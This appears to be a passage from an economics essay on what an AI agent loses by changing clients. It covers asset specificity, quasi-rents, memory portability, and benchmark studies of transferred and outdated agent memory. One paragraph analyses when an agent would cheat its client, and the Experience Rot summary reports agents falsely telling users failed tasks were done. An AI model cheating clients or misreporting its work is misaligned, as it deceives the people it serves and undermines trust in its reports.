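A vendor might adapt an AI agent for a company that makes tax software for insurers. The agent would know tax law, Java and insurance regulation. Like Lazear's managers, it would have no skill that only one firm can use, so the loss from leaving would depend on how lopsided its skills are and how similar other clients are to the present one.

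The agent is probably less lopsided than a human expert. People have limited time to study, so learning more tax law usually means learning less of something else. Training gives a current base model a good deal of knowledge about all three fields before anyone adapts it. If the agent had A = 100 and B = 90, it would lose 5 in the move from a weight of 0.8 to one of 0.3, compared with 40 for the worker in the table. The agent can be highly specialized by its vendor's standards and still be useful to most other clients.

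The agent's market looks thick in some respects. Many companies use the same few accounting programs, and Java is common everywhere, so potential clients' needs overlap a good deal. These clients can also try the agent on sample work while it keeps serving its present client, which no employee could do. Switching still takes effort, because somebody has to review the agent's security, give it access to data and connect it to the new client's systems. In Lazear's model, this effort would be a search cost.

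The market for the agent's knowledge of insurance rules is thin because only insurers and their suppliers need that knowledge, and if four insurers dominate a country, the agent may have few alternatives. Lazear suggests using an industry's concentration as a rough measure of how thin its market is. The agent would lose little by moving to another insurer's software supplier and more by moving to a maker of payroll software for restaurants, which would still use its knowledge of tax law and Java. Tax law is mostly national, so a client abroad would value less of what the agent knows.

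A vendor's expectations also matter, because the vendor usually decides what the agent learns. A vendor that sells the same product to thousands of companies knows that any of them may cancel, so it will train the agent for the average customer. Microsoft, which doesn't train its invoice agent's models on customers' data, seems to fit this pattern. A consultancy with a five-year contract to build an agent for one insurer has a *p* close to 1. It can reasonably train the agent for that insurer's unusual combination of needs, and its agent would lose more output if the contract ended early.

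The discussion so far concerns the agent's output. Its earnings after leaving are a separate matter, because a thick market for an AI agent's skills is likely to have many sellers as well as many buyers. Rival vendors can build similar agents on the same base models, and none will run out of copies to rent out. Competition could then push the price of the work toward the cost of running the agent, both at the present client and elsewhere. In that case, an agent that kept its own earnings would be useful to a new client but would be paid little more than its costs.

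Such an agent would have little to lose by cheating a client, since it was earning little there and could earn about as much elsewhere. The client's threat to end the relationship would deter it only if the client paid more than the going rate, or if other clients heard about the cheating and refused to hire the agent.

However thick the market, knowledge that no other client can use would still give the relationship some value. An example is the invoice agent's note about how quickly the plant manager answers queries.

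## Losing value elsewhere versus being left behind

People who change jobs rarely leave their knowledge and skills behind, though some may be worth less or even useless at the new job. An AI agent can also lose knowledge that would have been just as useful to its next client, because much of what it knows is stored in files and accounts that other parties hold.

Some human expertise is starting to be stored in files too. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that turn a worker's practices and rules of thumb into instructions that AI agents can follow without the worker. In the paper's experiment, 61 professionals did simulated office tasks and then decided whether to release the knowledge in their work. They were less willing to release it to AI systems than to other professionals. Workers who agree still take everything they know when they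 leave, but the employer keeps a copy of what they released and so loses less output.

### Four combinations

Whether a part of an agent is worth less elsewhere and whether the agent can take it are independent, which gives four combinations.

| | The agent can take it | It stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Worth as much elsewhere | General reasoning on a rented model | A licensed dataset useful to any rival |
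| Worth less elsewhere | Remembered names of one firm's approvers | A password to one firm's system |

Whoever runs the agent next rents the same model, so for as long as the developer offers it, the effect is the same as if the agent had taken the model with it. The dataset might be a database of suppliers' credit ratings that the invoice agent's company licenses from a data firm. It would be just as useful to a competitor, but the license covers only this company.

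The agent could copy the password as easily as the approvers' names, but the password stops working when the company closes the account, and it is useless anywhere else. An agent is worse off for leaving something behind only if that thing would have been useful elsewhere.

### Splitting the loss in two

Let S be everything the agent has while it works for the company, and K the part of S that it keeps after departure. Inside(S) is what the agent produces in a day at the present company. Outside(S) is what it would produce in its best alternative if it could take everything along, and outside(K) is what it will produce there with only the parts it keeps. The loss from leaving, measured in output, is inside(S) − outside(K). Subtracting outside(S) and adding it back gives

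loss = [inside(S) − outside(S)] + [outside(S) − outside(K)]

The equation is exact because outside(S) cancels. The left-hand bracket is the loss from poor fit, which would occur even if the agent could take everything. The right-hand bracket is the loss from the parts it leaves behind.

Suppose the invoice agent's work is worth 100 a day to its present company. It would be worth 70 a day to the next one if everything came along, and is worth 55 with what the agent can actually keep. The loss is 45 a day. Of this, 30 disappears because some of the agent's knowledge fits only one firm, and 15 because useful things stay behind. One set of parts that would produce these figures is:

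| Part | Worth per day at the present company | Worth per day elsewhere, if taken | Can the agent take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 55 | 55 | Yes |
| Knowledge of the company's approvers and habits | 30 | 0 | Yes |
| Licensed credit ratings | 15 | 15 | No |
| Total | 100 | 70 | It keeps 55 of the 70 |

Different changes reduce the two losses. A license that also covered the next client would cut the total from 45 to 30, but no export right or file format could cut it further. The remaining 30 would shrink only if the next client resembled the present one, as a sister company with the same head office might.

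Nobody observes outside(S) directly, because it describes a departure in which the agent leaves nothing behind. But a vendor with the necessary permissions could approximate it by running a fully equipped copy of the agent on another company's sample invoices.

The table adds up only because each part in it is useful by itself. The password isn't included because it produces nothing alone. But without it the agent can't get into the ledger and the other parts produce nothing either, so one could credit the password with the whole 100. The equation avoids this problem by comparing whole collections of parts, and it remains exact even when a single part has no clear value.

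The size of each bracket also depends on the order of the comparison. Suppose the company makes the agent leave its notes on the approvers behind as well. Outside(K) is still 55, because the notes are useless elsewhere, so the split is still 30 and 15. The comparison could instead start with what the agent would produce at its present company with only the parts it can keep. That is now 55, so the whole 45 would count as left behind and none as poor fit. The total is the same, but this order wrongly suggests that the agent would gain by taking its notes.

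Either bracket can be negative. An agent may find a client that suits it better, as some of Lazear's workers do, and some knowledge is harmful in a new setting. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a skill (a file of reusable instructions) for handling PDFs. Versions refined on the work of one professional role raised results in that role by 11.7 and 6.2 points but lowered results in the other role by 4.8 to 7.5 points. An agent that had to follow such a file everywhere would do better to leave it behind. An agent that could recognize when the file didn't apply would lose only the benefit the file had brought in the old role.

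### Asset specificity and quasi-rents

Economists of contracts call the loss from poor fit asset specificity. *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009) defines specific assets as those that can't move to other uses or users "without loss of productive value". They include machinery, sites and brand names as well as human skill. *Asset specificity and holdups* (Klein, 2009) gives the example of Fisher Body, which greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors and could not have switched quickly or cheaply to supplying other carmakers.

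Some assets are specific from the start, while others become specific during the contract. Williamson's example of the second kind is skill that people acquire by doing the work. Many suppliers may compete for a contract at first, but by renewal the present supplier has an advantage that no outsider can match. The invoice agent is in this position after six months of taking notes. Williamson adds that the parties can sometimes redesign a product to make it less specific, though it then performs somewhat worse. A vendor does much the same when it trains an agent for the average customer.

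In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) call the money at stake a quasi-rent, which they define as an asset's value in its present use minus its value in its next best use. They imagine a printing press whose owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day and pays $1,500 a day in operating costs. The remaining $4,000 just covers the cost of buying and installing the press. The press would be worth only $1,000 a day elsewhere, so the quasi-rent is $3,000 a day.

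A second publisher would pay $3,500 for the press where it stands, so the first publisher can break the agreement and push the price down almost to $3,500 before the owner would switch. The $2,000 difference is the appropriable part of the quasi-rent, the part the other side can take. If there were no second publisher, the whole $3,000 would be at risk. The owner can also threaten the publisher, since removing the press could stop the newspaper from appearing. Klein and colleagues note that newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers generally do not, because book publishers can wait for a press in another city.

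A press owner who switches publishers keeps the whole press, so K equals S, and the $2,000 loss comes entirely from poor fit rather than from anything left behind. Elsewhere, though, Klein and colleagues treat the two losses as one. They write that an installed asset may be "so expensive to remove or so specialized to a particular user" that its owner has to accept a lower price. They want to know how much one side can take from the other, so it doesn't matter why the owner can't do better elsewhere. For the invoice agent, the equivalent is the whole loss of 45, although only 30 of that reflects asset specificity, because any company could use the credit ratings.

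Many business agreements are too vague or too expensive to enforce in court, so businesses also rely on the threat of lost future business, as Klein and colleagues note. An agent that kept its earnings and received the full 100 a day would lose 45 a day if it cheated and had to leave. But this gap also exposes the agent to hold-up, because the company could cut its pay to 56 and the agent would still do better by staying. The agent would then lose only 1 a day by cheating, although its departure would still reduce output by 45. A large loss from leaving is therefore a good deterrent only if something stops the company from cutting the agent's pay in this way.

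### What decides whether a part can be taken

A part is left behind if the agent, or the people moving the agent, can't get at it, don't have permission to take it or can't use it afterwards. Access depends mainly on physical custody, permission on the law, and later use on the file format.

The most obvious obstacle is that a consumer assistant's memory usually sits on its provider's servers, so the user can take only what the provider hands over. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how users can view what Claude has stored about them, or ask it to write out its memories word for word, and copy the text to another service. To bring memories in, the user gives the old assistant a ready-made prompt asking for everything it has stored and pastes the answer into Claude, so anything the answer omits is not transferred. Anthropic calls the import experimental and warns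 that Claude may not retain personal details unrelated to work.

Google also offers an import. According to *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, Google saves imported chats in the user's activity record and uses that data to improve its services, including by training AI models. Moving a memory to a new host can therefore give that host a copy to use for its own purposes.

Business agents face stricter terms. If the invoice agent's company kept its ledger in software from SAP, a large supplier of business systems, SAP's rules would apply to the agent. SAP's API policy (SAP, 2026) allows large-scale data extraction through its programming interfaces only by routes SAP endorses, and it sets the same condition for AI systems that plan and carry out their own sequences of calls. SAP may slow down or cut off access for anyone who breaks the rules. An agent that could read every supplier's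 price history one invoice at a time might therefore have no permitted way to copy the whole history, even if its client agreed.

A contract term can also become a technical barrier. ASUG, an association of SAP customers, reports that on June 9, 2026, SAP began enforcing its rules on one extraction method with a security patch that blocks noncompliant calls. ASUG says AI agents can still use other routes, including a gateway for outside tools and connections to SAP's own agents. The policy doesn't change any legal duty SAP has to let data out, for example when a customer switches supplier. Such a duty would normally help a company moving its ledger, but not an agent leaving the company.

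Trade-secret law can forbid taking something even when no contract mentions it. Broadly, it protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Negotiated supplier prices could easily qualify. Courts have traditionally let departing employees use their general skill and experience, but not their employer's secrets. It isn't clear how they would apply that distinction to an agent's memory, where a general lesson about reading invoices may be in the same file as a confidential price. Because the memory is a file, a court might well be quicker to compare it to a copied document than to an employee's experience.

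Crimmins suggests designing workplace systems to store an organization's data apart from a professional's methods, so that the professional can take the methods and leave the data behind. Separate storage would also help a departing agent, because a cautious company will refuse to release the agent's general lessons if nobody can separate them from the company's secrets.

The remaining obstacle is the file format. Agent Skills is an open format that Anthropic developed for giving agents reusable instructions. A skill is a folder containing a text file with a name, a description and instructions, plus optional scripts and reference documents. Many competing products support the format, including OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, reported the format's release as an open standard in December 2025 and called it heavily under-specified, so two products may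 handle the same folder somewhat differently.

An open format ensures only that other software can open the file. Agent Skills' *Specification* includes an optional license field, and one of its examples reads "Proprietary". Another optional field can name the product a skill was designed for. The project's overview recommends the format for storing knowledge specific to one company or team. The resulting folders are portable, as Agent Skills says, but a folder of one company's approval rules would be worth little to another company.

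Sometimes the customer has a file that no other provider's model can read. *Compaction* describes how OpenAI's server shortens the record of a long task by condensing earlier work into an encrypted item, which the customer's software stores and sends back with the next request. OpenAI says the item is not meant for people to interpret, and that developers can drop the older material to keep requests small. A developer who deletes that material altogether has a summary that works only with OpenAI's service, and no readable version to give to another model.

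### A memory file that only one model reads well

A file can also pass all these tests and still lose value when another model reads it. Suppose the invoice agent may lawfully take its notes on how hauliers across the country lay out their invoices. At any company, the notes are worth 10 a day in output with the model that wrote them, but only 4 with any other model. The next client runs a different model, so the agent loses 6 a day.

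This file doesn't fit well anywhere in the four-way table. The agent can take it, and it would be as useful to other companies as to the present one, but its value depends on another part, the old model. The equation can be used to classify the loss once we know why the model changes. If the agent has to leave the old model behind, outside(S) includes the model and outside(K) does not, so the 6 counts as a loss from parts left behind. If the agent could bring the old model but no other client would allow it, the file's notes would be worth only 4 elsewhere even if the agent took everything, so the 6 counts as a loss from poor fit. Access to the old model would recover the 6 in the first case, while in the second the agent would need a client that allows the old model.

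Skill files seem to work better with some models than with others. *SkillRevise* (2026) tested four other models on 57 tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved. Each model attempted the tasks with no skill file, with GPT-5.5's finished skill files, and with files revised for that model.

| Model | Tasks solved with no file | With GPT-5.5's file | With a file revised for it | Share of the gain that GPT-5.5's file provided |
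|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 16 | 33 | 41 | 68% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 27 | 38 | 54% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 16 | 19 | 33 | 18% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 6 | 11 | 26 | 25% |

The borrowed files helped every model, but two of the four got a quarter or less of the possible gain. The choice of tasks probably makes the borrowed files look more useful than they are, since GPT-5.5 had already succeeded on every task. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents, which did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own.

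Other results suggest that which model wrote the file can matter more than which model reads it. In *SkillCraft* (2026), four models from different companies each completed all eight hard tasks using skills written by Claude. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 50.5% to 18.1% on one benchmark when it used skills from a small Qwen model, and rose to 63.4% with skills from a larger one. On another benchmark, the small model's skills slightly lowered its own score but raised the larger model's from 42.1% to 52.9%.

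*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) is the most careful test of moving a memory between models. Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial work histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so no model could know them from training. Two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each turned the histories into notes. Both models then answered the questions from each set of notes.

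Qwen answered 47.2% of the questions correctly from its own notes and 33.9% from Llama's. Llama also did better with Qwen's notes, scoring 47.5% instead of 37.6% with its own, so the gap came from Llama taking worse notes rather than from Qwen having trouble reading another model's. In an earlier check, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 85.6% for Qwen's. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the notes' overall shortfall to information lost while writing them, and a partial attempt to rewrite them in the new reader's style recovered nothing.

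Their results also suggest a remedy. When both models had to record facts in the same fixed structure, such as project, deadline and date, it barely mattered which model had written the records. Qwen scored 98.8% with either model's records and Llama about 84.5%. The structure was designed for these particular histories, so a real company's messier business might not fit one as well. Larger models may also take better notes than either of these. Still, a vendor that wants an agent's knowledge to survive a change of model would do well to store facts such as payment terms in fixed fields and keep free-form notes for the rest.

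When the notes are poor, the original history may be the only way to repair them. Rewriting the old notes without the original history never brought accuracy back to 90% of what the new model achieved with its own notes. With the history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76, while Llama always ran out of space before finishing. Much of the invoice agent's history consists of the company's emails, invoices and ledger entries, so the agent may be free to take its notes but have to leave behind the records it would need to repair them.

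## Knowledge of a workplace held in an agent's memory

After six months, the invoice agent's notes hold many facts about one company, such as which account takes fuel surcharges, who approves large payments and where the old contracts are. No base model has these facts, because nobody published them. How much they add to the loss when the agent leaves depends on how much they improve its work at this company and whether they help or hinder it at the next client.

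### What remembering a workplace adds

*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReScopeBench, a benchmark built to compare agents that remember a workplace with agents that don't. It has 352 tasks set in 18 simulated workplaces, including a cinema's booking system, a clinic's appointment desk and a factory's order records. An agent gets 16, 24 or 32 tasks in a row in each workplace. The instructions explain how to operate the tools but leave out local facts, such as where things are stored and which conditions an order must meet. The agent has to discover these by using the tools.

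Each of 20 models worked through every series twice. In one run, it kept its notes, skill files and past records from task to task. In the other, the researchers cleared them after each task.

| Model | Score without memory | Score with memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 25.86 | 81.12 | 55.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.94 | 74.98 | 53.04 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.84 | 73.97 | 49.13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20.07 | 62.48 | 42.41 |
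| GPT-5.4 | 0.09 | 14.96 | 14.87 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

Sixteen of the 20 models scored between 18 and 26 out of 100 without memory, so a better model could hardly make up for not knowing the workplace. With memory, the same sixteen scored between 54 and 82. But memory did little for a model that couldn't take good notes or use them. Qwen3.5-9B recorded less than a fifth of the facts on the researchers' list and gained almost nothing. GPT-5.4 recorded nearly half of the facts about how its workplaces were organized but still scored only 15.

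The gains are large partly because ReScopeBench limits how much an agent can look up and do in each workplace. Huang and colleagues deliberately set the limits high enough for an agent to finish the tasks and correct outdated facts, but too low for it to search everything again each time. The benchmark therefore measures how much memory helps when information is hard to rediscover. Memory would help an agent that had to email the plant manager about every surcharge much more than one that could query a database a thousand times for a few cents.

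ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 long tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing, with no memory of the others. The continuous run scored 43.0 on average, and the best of the separate attempts scored 36.1. This gain of 6.9 points is far smaller than the one in ReScopeBench, probably because each fresh attempt had two hours to relearn the task and only the best of the six counted. The gain also comes from experience of a single task, which is narrower than knowledge of a workplace.

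Neither gain measures what a client would permanently lose by changing agents. In ReScopeBench, the agents without memory forgot everything after every task, whereas a replacement agent would start from nothing only once. The agents with memory also knew nothing on their first task, and their scores rose over the series. Suppose a replacement's success rate starts 50 percentage points below the old agent's and the gap closes evenly over 20 tasks. The replacement is 25 points behind on average, so it completes about five fewer tasks in that period and then matches the old agent. A company with a thousand invoices a month would barely notice, but a company that needs the agent for only 20 difficult tasks a year would have about five fewer of them completed in the first year.

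Newcomers may also be catching up faster. *EdgeBench* measured how much agents improved in their first two hours on 18 tasks where the models started from similar scores. Among leading models released since September 2025, that improvement doubled about every three months.

The company loses even less if it keeps the old agent's notes and gives them to the replacement. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, tested this with a fresh agent that had taken no part in the earlier work. Records from previous runs raised its mean score on a benchmark of professional tasks from 20.64 to 48.44. The share of tasks on which it scored below zero, meaning that it did more harm than good, fell from 21% to 4%. The records came from the same benchmark and may have covered the same tasks, so an ordinary handover would probably bring a smaller gain. Still, the fresh agent benefited from records it hadn't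 written, so an agent that has to leave its notes behind can lose a great deal while its client, who still has them, loses little.

### What a newcomer can read for itself

Software projects offer a test of how much local knowledge helps in ordinary work. More than 60,000 open-source repositories (collections of a project's code) now include a context file, often called AGENTS.md, that tells coding agents how the code is organized, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. The file gives a new agent some of what an experienced colleague knows. If local knowledge usually helped as much as it did in ReScopeBench, context files should help a lot.

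Two studies from 2026 found little or no benefit. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, gave four coding agents 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from lesser-known ones whose developers had written context files. Files the agents generated lowered success by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was large enough to rule out chance. The generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% or more, because agents followed the instructions in them and so ran more tests and read more code. Repository overviews did not help the agents find the right files sooner.

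Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on up to 17 tasks from three repositories, for a total of 288 runs. Claude Code succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex succeeded in 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The study was small and had only a 57% chance of detecting even a true difference of 30 percentage points. Its results are consistent with the larger study's but would not be convincing alone.

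One explanation is that a context file mostly repeats what the agent could find out in a few steps by reading the repository. Gloaguen and colleagues tested this by deleting the rest of the documentation, including the example code, before the agents started work. Generated context files then raised success by 2.7 points on average. This gain fits the explanation but is small, perhaps because the agents could still read the code itself. The researchers left Claude Code out of this test to save money.

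*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a sharper test by varying what the documentation said. Agents did small jobs in a calendar, a task list and a mail program, and could always search the current documentation. When it was complete, agents new to a program succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, depending on the kind of task, and agents with valid experience succeeded in all of them, so experience raised the success rate by at most 12 percentage points. In other runs, the documentation left out what some numbers meant. For example, it stated that a task's priority runs from 1 to 4, but not which end is the highest. Newcomers then succeeded in 63% of tasks and experienced agents in 100%, a difference of 37 points. The two settings didn't use exactly the same tasks, but the results are what one would expect if experience matters most when newcomers can't look up what they need.

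Khatri offers an alternative explanation. In the runs that nearly succeeded, the agents seemed to lack skill more than local knowledge. One task required software to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. An ordinary context file would not have specified which design to choose. The explanations are compatible, and this one is probably partly right too. Local knowledge helps if the task depends on it and the newcomer can't easily get it. Huang and colleagues built tasks that met both conditions, but many coding tasks meet neither. Khatri leaves open whether a file would help if it contained a fact that the agent could not infer.

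One file in Khatri's study came close to containing such a fact. It included a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, which an agent can read in a second but would otherwise learn by waiting. With the warning in its instructions, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.44 times per run instead of 3.67, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds, but it didn't succeed more often. This evidence is only suggestive, because Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards, on five tasks, and Codex showed nothing similar.

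Knowledge that a newcomer can easily read therefore gives the agent already in place little advantage. A company can make itself less dependent on its invoice agent by writing a page about which accounts it uses for what. A replacement that reads the page will handle fuel surcharges correctly from the first day. Nobody is likely to write down how quickly the plant manager answers queries, so the old agent would keep that part of its advantage.

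### Which memories help with other kinds of work

Knowledge that is valuable with one client may also be useful to others. *Memory Transfer Learning* tested this with coding agents on six benchmarks, ranging from programming puzzles to scientific computing. An agent working on one benchmark could draw only on memories from the other five. The researchers stored each experience in four forms, from a full record of commands and results to a short general insight that left out file names and other details.

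The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts. It includes the average and the two benchmarks on which full records lowered the score.

| Form of memory | Average of six benchmarks | Work in a command-line terminal | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0.315 | 0.667 |
| Full record of commands and results | 0.534 | 0.270 | 0.583 |
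| Reusable sequence of steps | 0.538 | 0.348 | 0.583 |
| Summary of what happened and why | 0.546 | 0.371 | 0.667 |
| General insight | 0.560 | 0.360 | 0.750 |

The more general the memory, the more it helped on average. Two other models also gained from insights, by 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points. The drops on single benchmarks are less certain than the averages. The machine-learning scores move in steps of one twelfth, so a single task may explain the drop there. When the researchers compared insights with one another, the more general ones, from which a model could not guess the original task, also helped slightly more than those that revealed it.

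Most of the benefit came from good working habits, and knowledge of particular algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. The researchers looked at tasks that an agent failed without memory and solved with an insight. In one, the agent fixed a bug in Django, a widely used web framework, after an insight from programming puzzles led it to write a quick test for every small fix. A good model already has most such habits, which limits how much general notes can help a departing agent. All six benchmarks involve programming, so they show how memories carry over between kinds of coding work. An invoice agent that moved into customer service might gain less.

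Memories can also make agents perform worse, which researchers call negative transfer. *Memory Transfer Learning* found that agents sometimes failed with memories on tasks they had completed without them. Some had retrieved a memory that only superficially resembled the new task and started from its assumptions. One agent, for example, used a routine for writing files in R when working on a C++ program. Others ran a check they remembered from earlier work and overlooked what the new task required. Agents could also follow a habit that had worked elsewhere instead of the instructions.

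A model gained little from using its own memories rather than another model's. On three benchmarks, GPT-5-mini solved 54.3% of tasks per attempt with its own memories, 52.8% with Qwen's and 51.5% with none. Qwen did equally well with either set.

Memory can make an agent perform worse even when its workplace hasn't changed. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared six memory systems on GAIA, a benchmark of 301 questions that require several steps of research and tool use. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna without memory answered 48.17% correctly. The researchers' own memory system raised this to 52.16%, but all five rival systems lowered it, to between 41.86% and 47.51%. The best rival answered only two fewer questions correctly than the agent without memory, which could easily be chance, but the worst answered 19 fewer. With another model, one of the five rivals did better than no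 memory, and on a benchmark of household tasks three did. The researchers adapted the rival systems to the test themselves, so each might score higher if its own developers set it up.

XferAgent keeps two kinds of memory, an agent's own notes and notes shared between agents. An agent's own notes can include details of how it did a task. The system removes the original task, the answer and the full record of steps from a note before sharing it. With only its own notes, an agent scored 46.84%, slightly below its score with no memory. With only shared notes, it scored 50.83%. The gap of 12 questions is modest, but it is consistent with *Memory Transfer Learning*. Details that would help an agent repeat a task seem to hinder it when the next task is different.

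Choosing among the notes also mattered. XferAgent ranks notes partly by how well agents did when they used them before. Without that ranking, its score fell to the same score the agent got with no memory. A departing agent that takes many notes with it may gain nothing if neither it nor the next client has a good way to pick the useful ones.

### When old knowledge does harm

The strongest evidence of harm comes from the part of *Experience Rot* that changed a program between two tasks. An agent first completed a task, such as setting a priority when 4 was the highest. It then did a similar task, either on the same version or on one with a single detail changed, such as 1 being the highest. Nobody told the agent about the change. Real software contains such conflicts. Xu and colleagues found that Todoist's documentation and two tools for connecting agents to the to-do list program differ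 on whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest.

With incomplete documentation, success depended on what the agent had experienced:

| Experience before the final task | Success |
|---|---|
| Same version of the program | 100% |
| None | 63% |
| Earlier version, now out of date | 23% |

Agents without experience succeeded in 63% of runs because their own assumptions were often right. They succeeded every time when the program counted January as month 1, and in 40% of runs when it counted January as month 0. Agents with outdated experience used the old meaning on their first try in every run. Some checked the result and corrected it, but in 92% of the failed runs the agent told the user that the task was done.

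When the documentation was complete, newcomers almost always succeeded, but agents with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49% of tasks. These agents rarely looked anything up, because their earlier success gave them no reason to. More experience lowered their success rate further, which in one series of tests fell from 46% after one earlier task to 33% after three and 26% after ten.

If these figures carried over to a change of client, they would give part of the loss from leaving an unusual sign. Take the success rate as the measure of output. The agent achieves 100 with its present client. At a client with the opposite conventions, it would achieve 23 if it took its notes along, which is outside(S), and 63 if it left them behind, which is outside(K). The loss from leaving is then

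[100 − 23] + [23 − 63] = 77 − 40 = 37

The loss from poor fit is 77, and the loss from leaving the notes behind is minus 40. A company that wiped the agent's memory at departure would therefore reduce the agent's loss from 77 to 37.

An agent usually can't be sure whether its next client shares its old client's conventions. Let *q* be the chance that it does. If the agent relies on its old notes, it succeeds 100*q* + 23(1 − *q*) percent of the time, which beats a newcomer's 63% only if *q* is above 0.52. Complete documentation makes a fresh start safer, so the agent has less to gain from its old notes. Even if newcomers succeed only 88% of the time and misled agents as much as 49%, the figures most favorable to memory, *q* has to be above 0.76.

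These calculations assume that the agent always trusts its notes, even where they no longer apply. It is hard to judge from *Experience Rot* how often a real agent would do this, because changing clients differs from the paper's experiment in several ways.

The changes in the experiment were silent, whereas an agent ordinarily knows when it has a new client. Knowing may not help much by itself, since a notice that the program had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. But a different company name, mailbox and ledger are a stronger signal than a notice about a familiar program. The experiment also stayed within one program, where everything except a single detail looked the same. A new client often uses other software, which would reject the old commands with an error that the agent could see, but the programs in the experiment accepted wrong commands without showing an error.

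The six models may not be typical either. They did not include the leading GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and they differed a good deal from one another. Qwen3.8-Flash, for example, checked the result of every change it made and nearly always recovered. The main results also come from agents that still had the whole earlier conversation, whereas a departing agent would more often carry notes. In tests where the agent needed its earlier experience to do the task at all, outdated experience lowered success by 53 points when it was in the conversation and by 20 to 30 points when it was in notes or skill files. Xu and colleagues did not preregister the tests with incomplete documentation, though they preregistered most of the others.

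Outdated memory was more useful in ReScopeBench, where workplaces also changed without notice, 26 times in all. On the first tasks affected by these changes, each of the 20 models scored higher with memory than it averaged without it. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 39.10 on these tasks, well below its usual 73.97 but above the 24.84 it averaged with no memory. The averages cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Memory probably did better here because each change affected only some of the facts, and the rest of the agent's notes stayed true. If the agent moved to a new client, most of its notes about the old one would be wrong or irrelevant.

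The agents in ReScopeBench corrected their notes, but slowly. When an agent had recorded the old facts properly, its notes contained 21% of the facts that replaced them after the first affected task and 65% after the fourth. The notes kept about 90% of what was still true. Knowledge of a workplace therefore loses value when the workplace changes, even if the agent stays. If the invoice agent's company replaced its accounting software, the agent would for a while have less of an advantage over a newcomer, and the company would lose less output if the agent left then than if it had left a month earlier.

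The experiment is most like a change of client when both clients use the same program in different ways. Suppose one company enters credit notes as negative amounts, and another enters them as positive amounts under a separate heading. If the program accepts both, an agent that moves from one company to the other and keeps its old method gets no error and reports that it has finished. Clients with the same software would also seem the most attractive to a departing agent.

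Checking the result reduces the danger but requires more calls to the model. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back what they had stored and fix any mismatch, the success rate with outdated experience and incomplete documentation rose from 23% to 69%. These agents needed 10.6 calls per task, compared with 3.1 for an agent whose experience was still valid. A vendor might reasonably run such checks during an agent's first weeks with a client and relax them later.

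### From the most general memories to the most specific

On this evidence, the contents of the invoice agent's memory can be put in a rough order, starting with the most general.

| Content | Example | Worth to the present client | Worth elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working habits | Check that the lines add up to the total before submitting | Modest, because good models have most of them already | About the same |
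| Knowledge of a trade or a common program | How hauliers lay out their invoices | Considerable if the agent can't easily look it up | About the same at clients with similar work |
| Detailed records of past tasks | Every step taken to post one difficult invoice | High if the same case comes up again | Small on average, and sometimes negative |
| One company's conventions | Fuel surcharges count as transport | High if nobody has written them down | Positive at clients that share them, negative at clients that don't |
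| One company's names and locations | Who approves payments at the plant | High if they are hard to find out | None |

The evidence is strongest for working habits and detailed records, which *Memory Transfer Learning* compared directly. The placement of trade knowledge is based partly on Nie and colleagues' finding that a fresh agent gained a lot from records of similar tasks, and the last row is based mostly on common sense.

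Harm doesn't increase steadily down the table. Names and locations are the most specific knowledge, but they are fairly safe to carry, because an agent that writes to an approver who doesn't exist at the new company soon gets an error. A convention is more dangerous because it looks like general knowledge. The note "book fuel surcharges as transport" doesn't mention a company, so an agent could easily mistake it for a general accounting rule. Adding the company's name and a date would make the note easier to discard, but such labels are unlikely to be enough by themselves. Xu and colleagues found that recording the program's version in the notes helped their agents only slightly.

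The agent would therefore lose much of its memory's value by leaving, even if it were allowed to copy every file. The facts that raised scores by around 50 points in ReScopeBench belong mainly in the last two rows, while the general insights in *Memory Transfer Learning* added fewer than 4 points. The tests are too different to compare exactly, but the size of the gap suggests that only a small part of the notes' value would carry over to the next client, where the agent would have new facts to learn.

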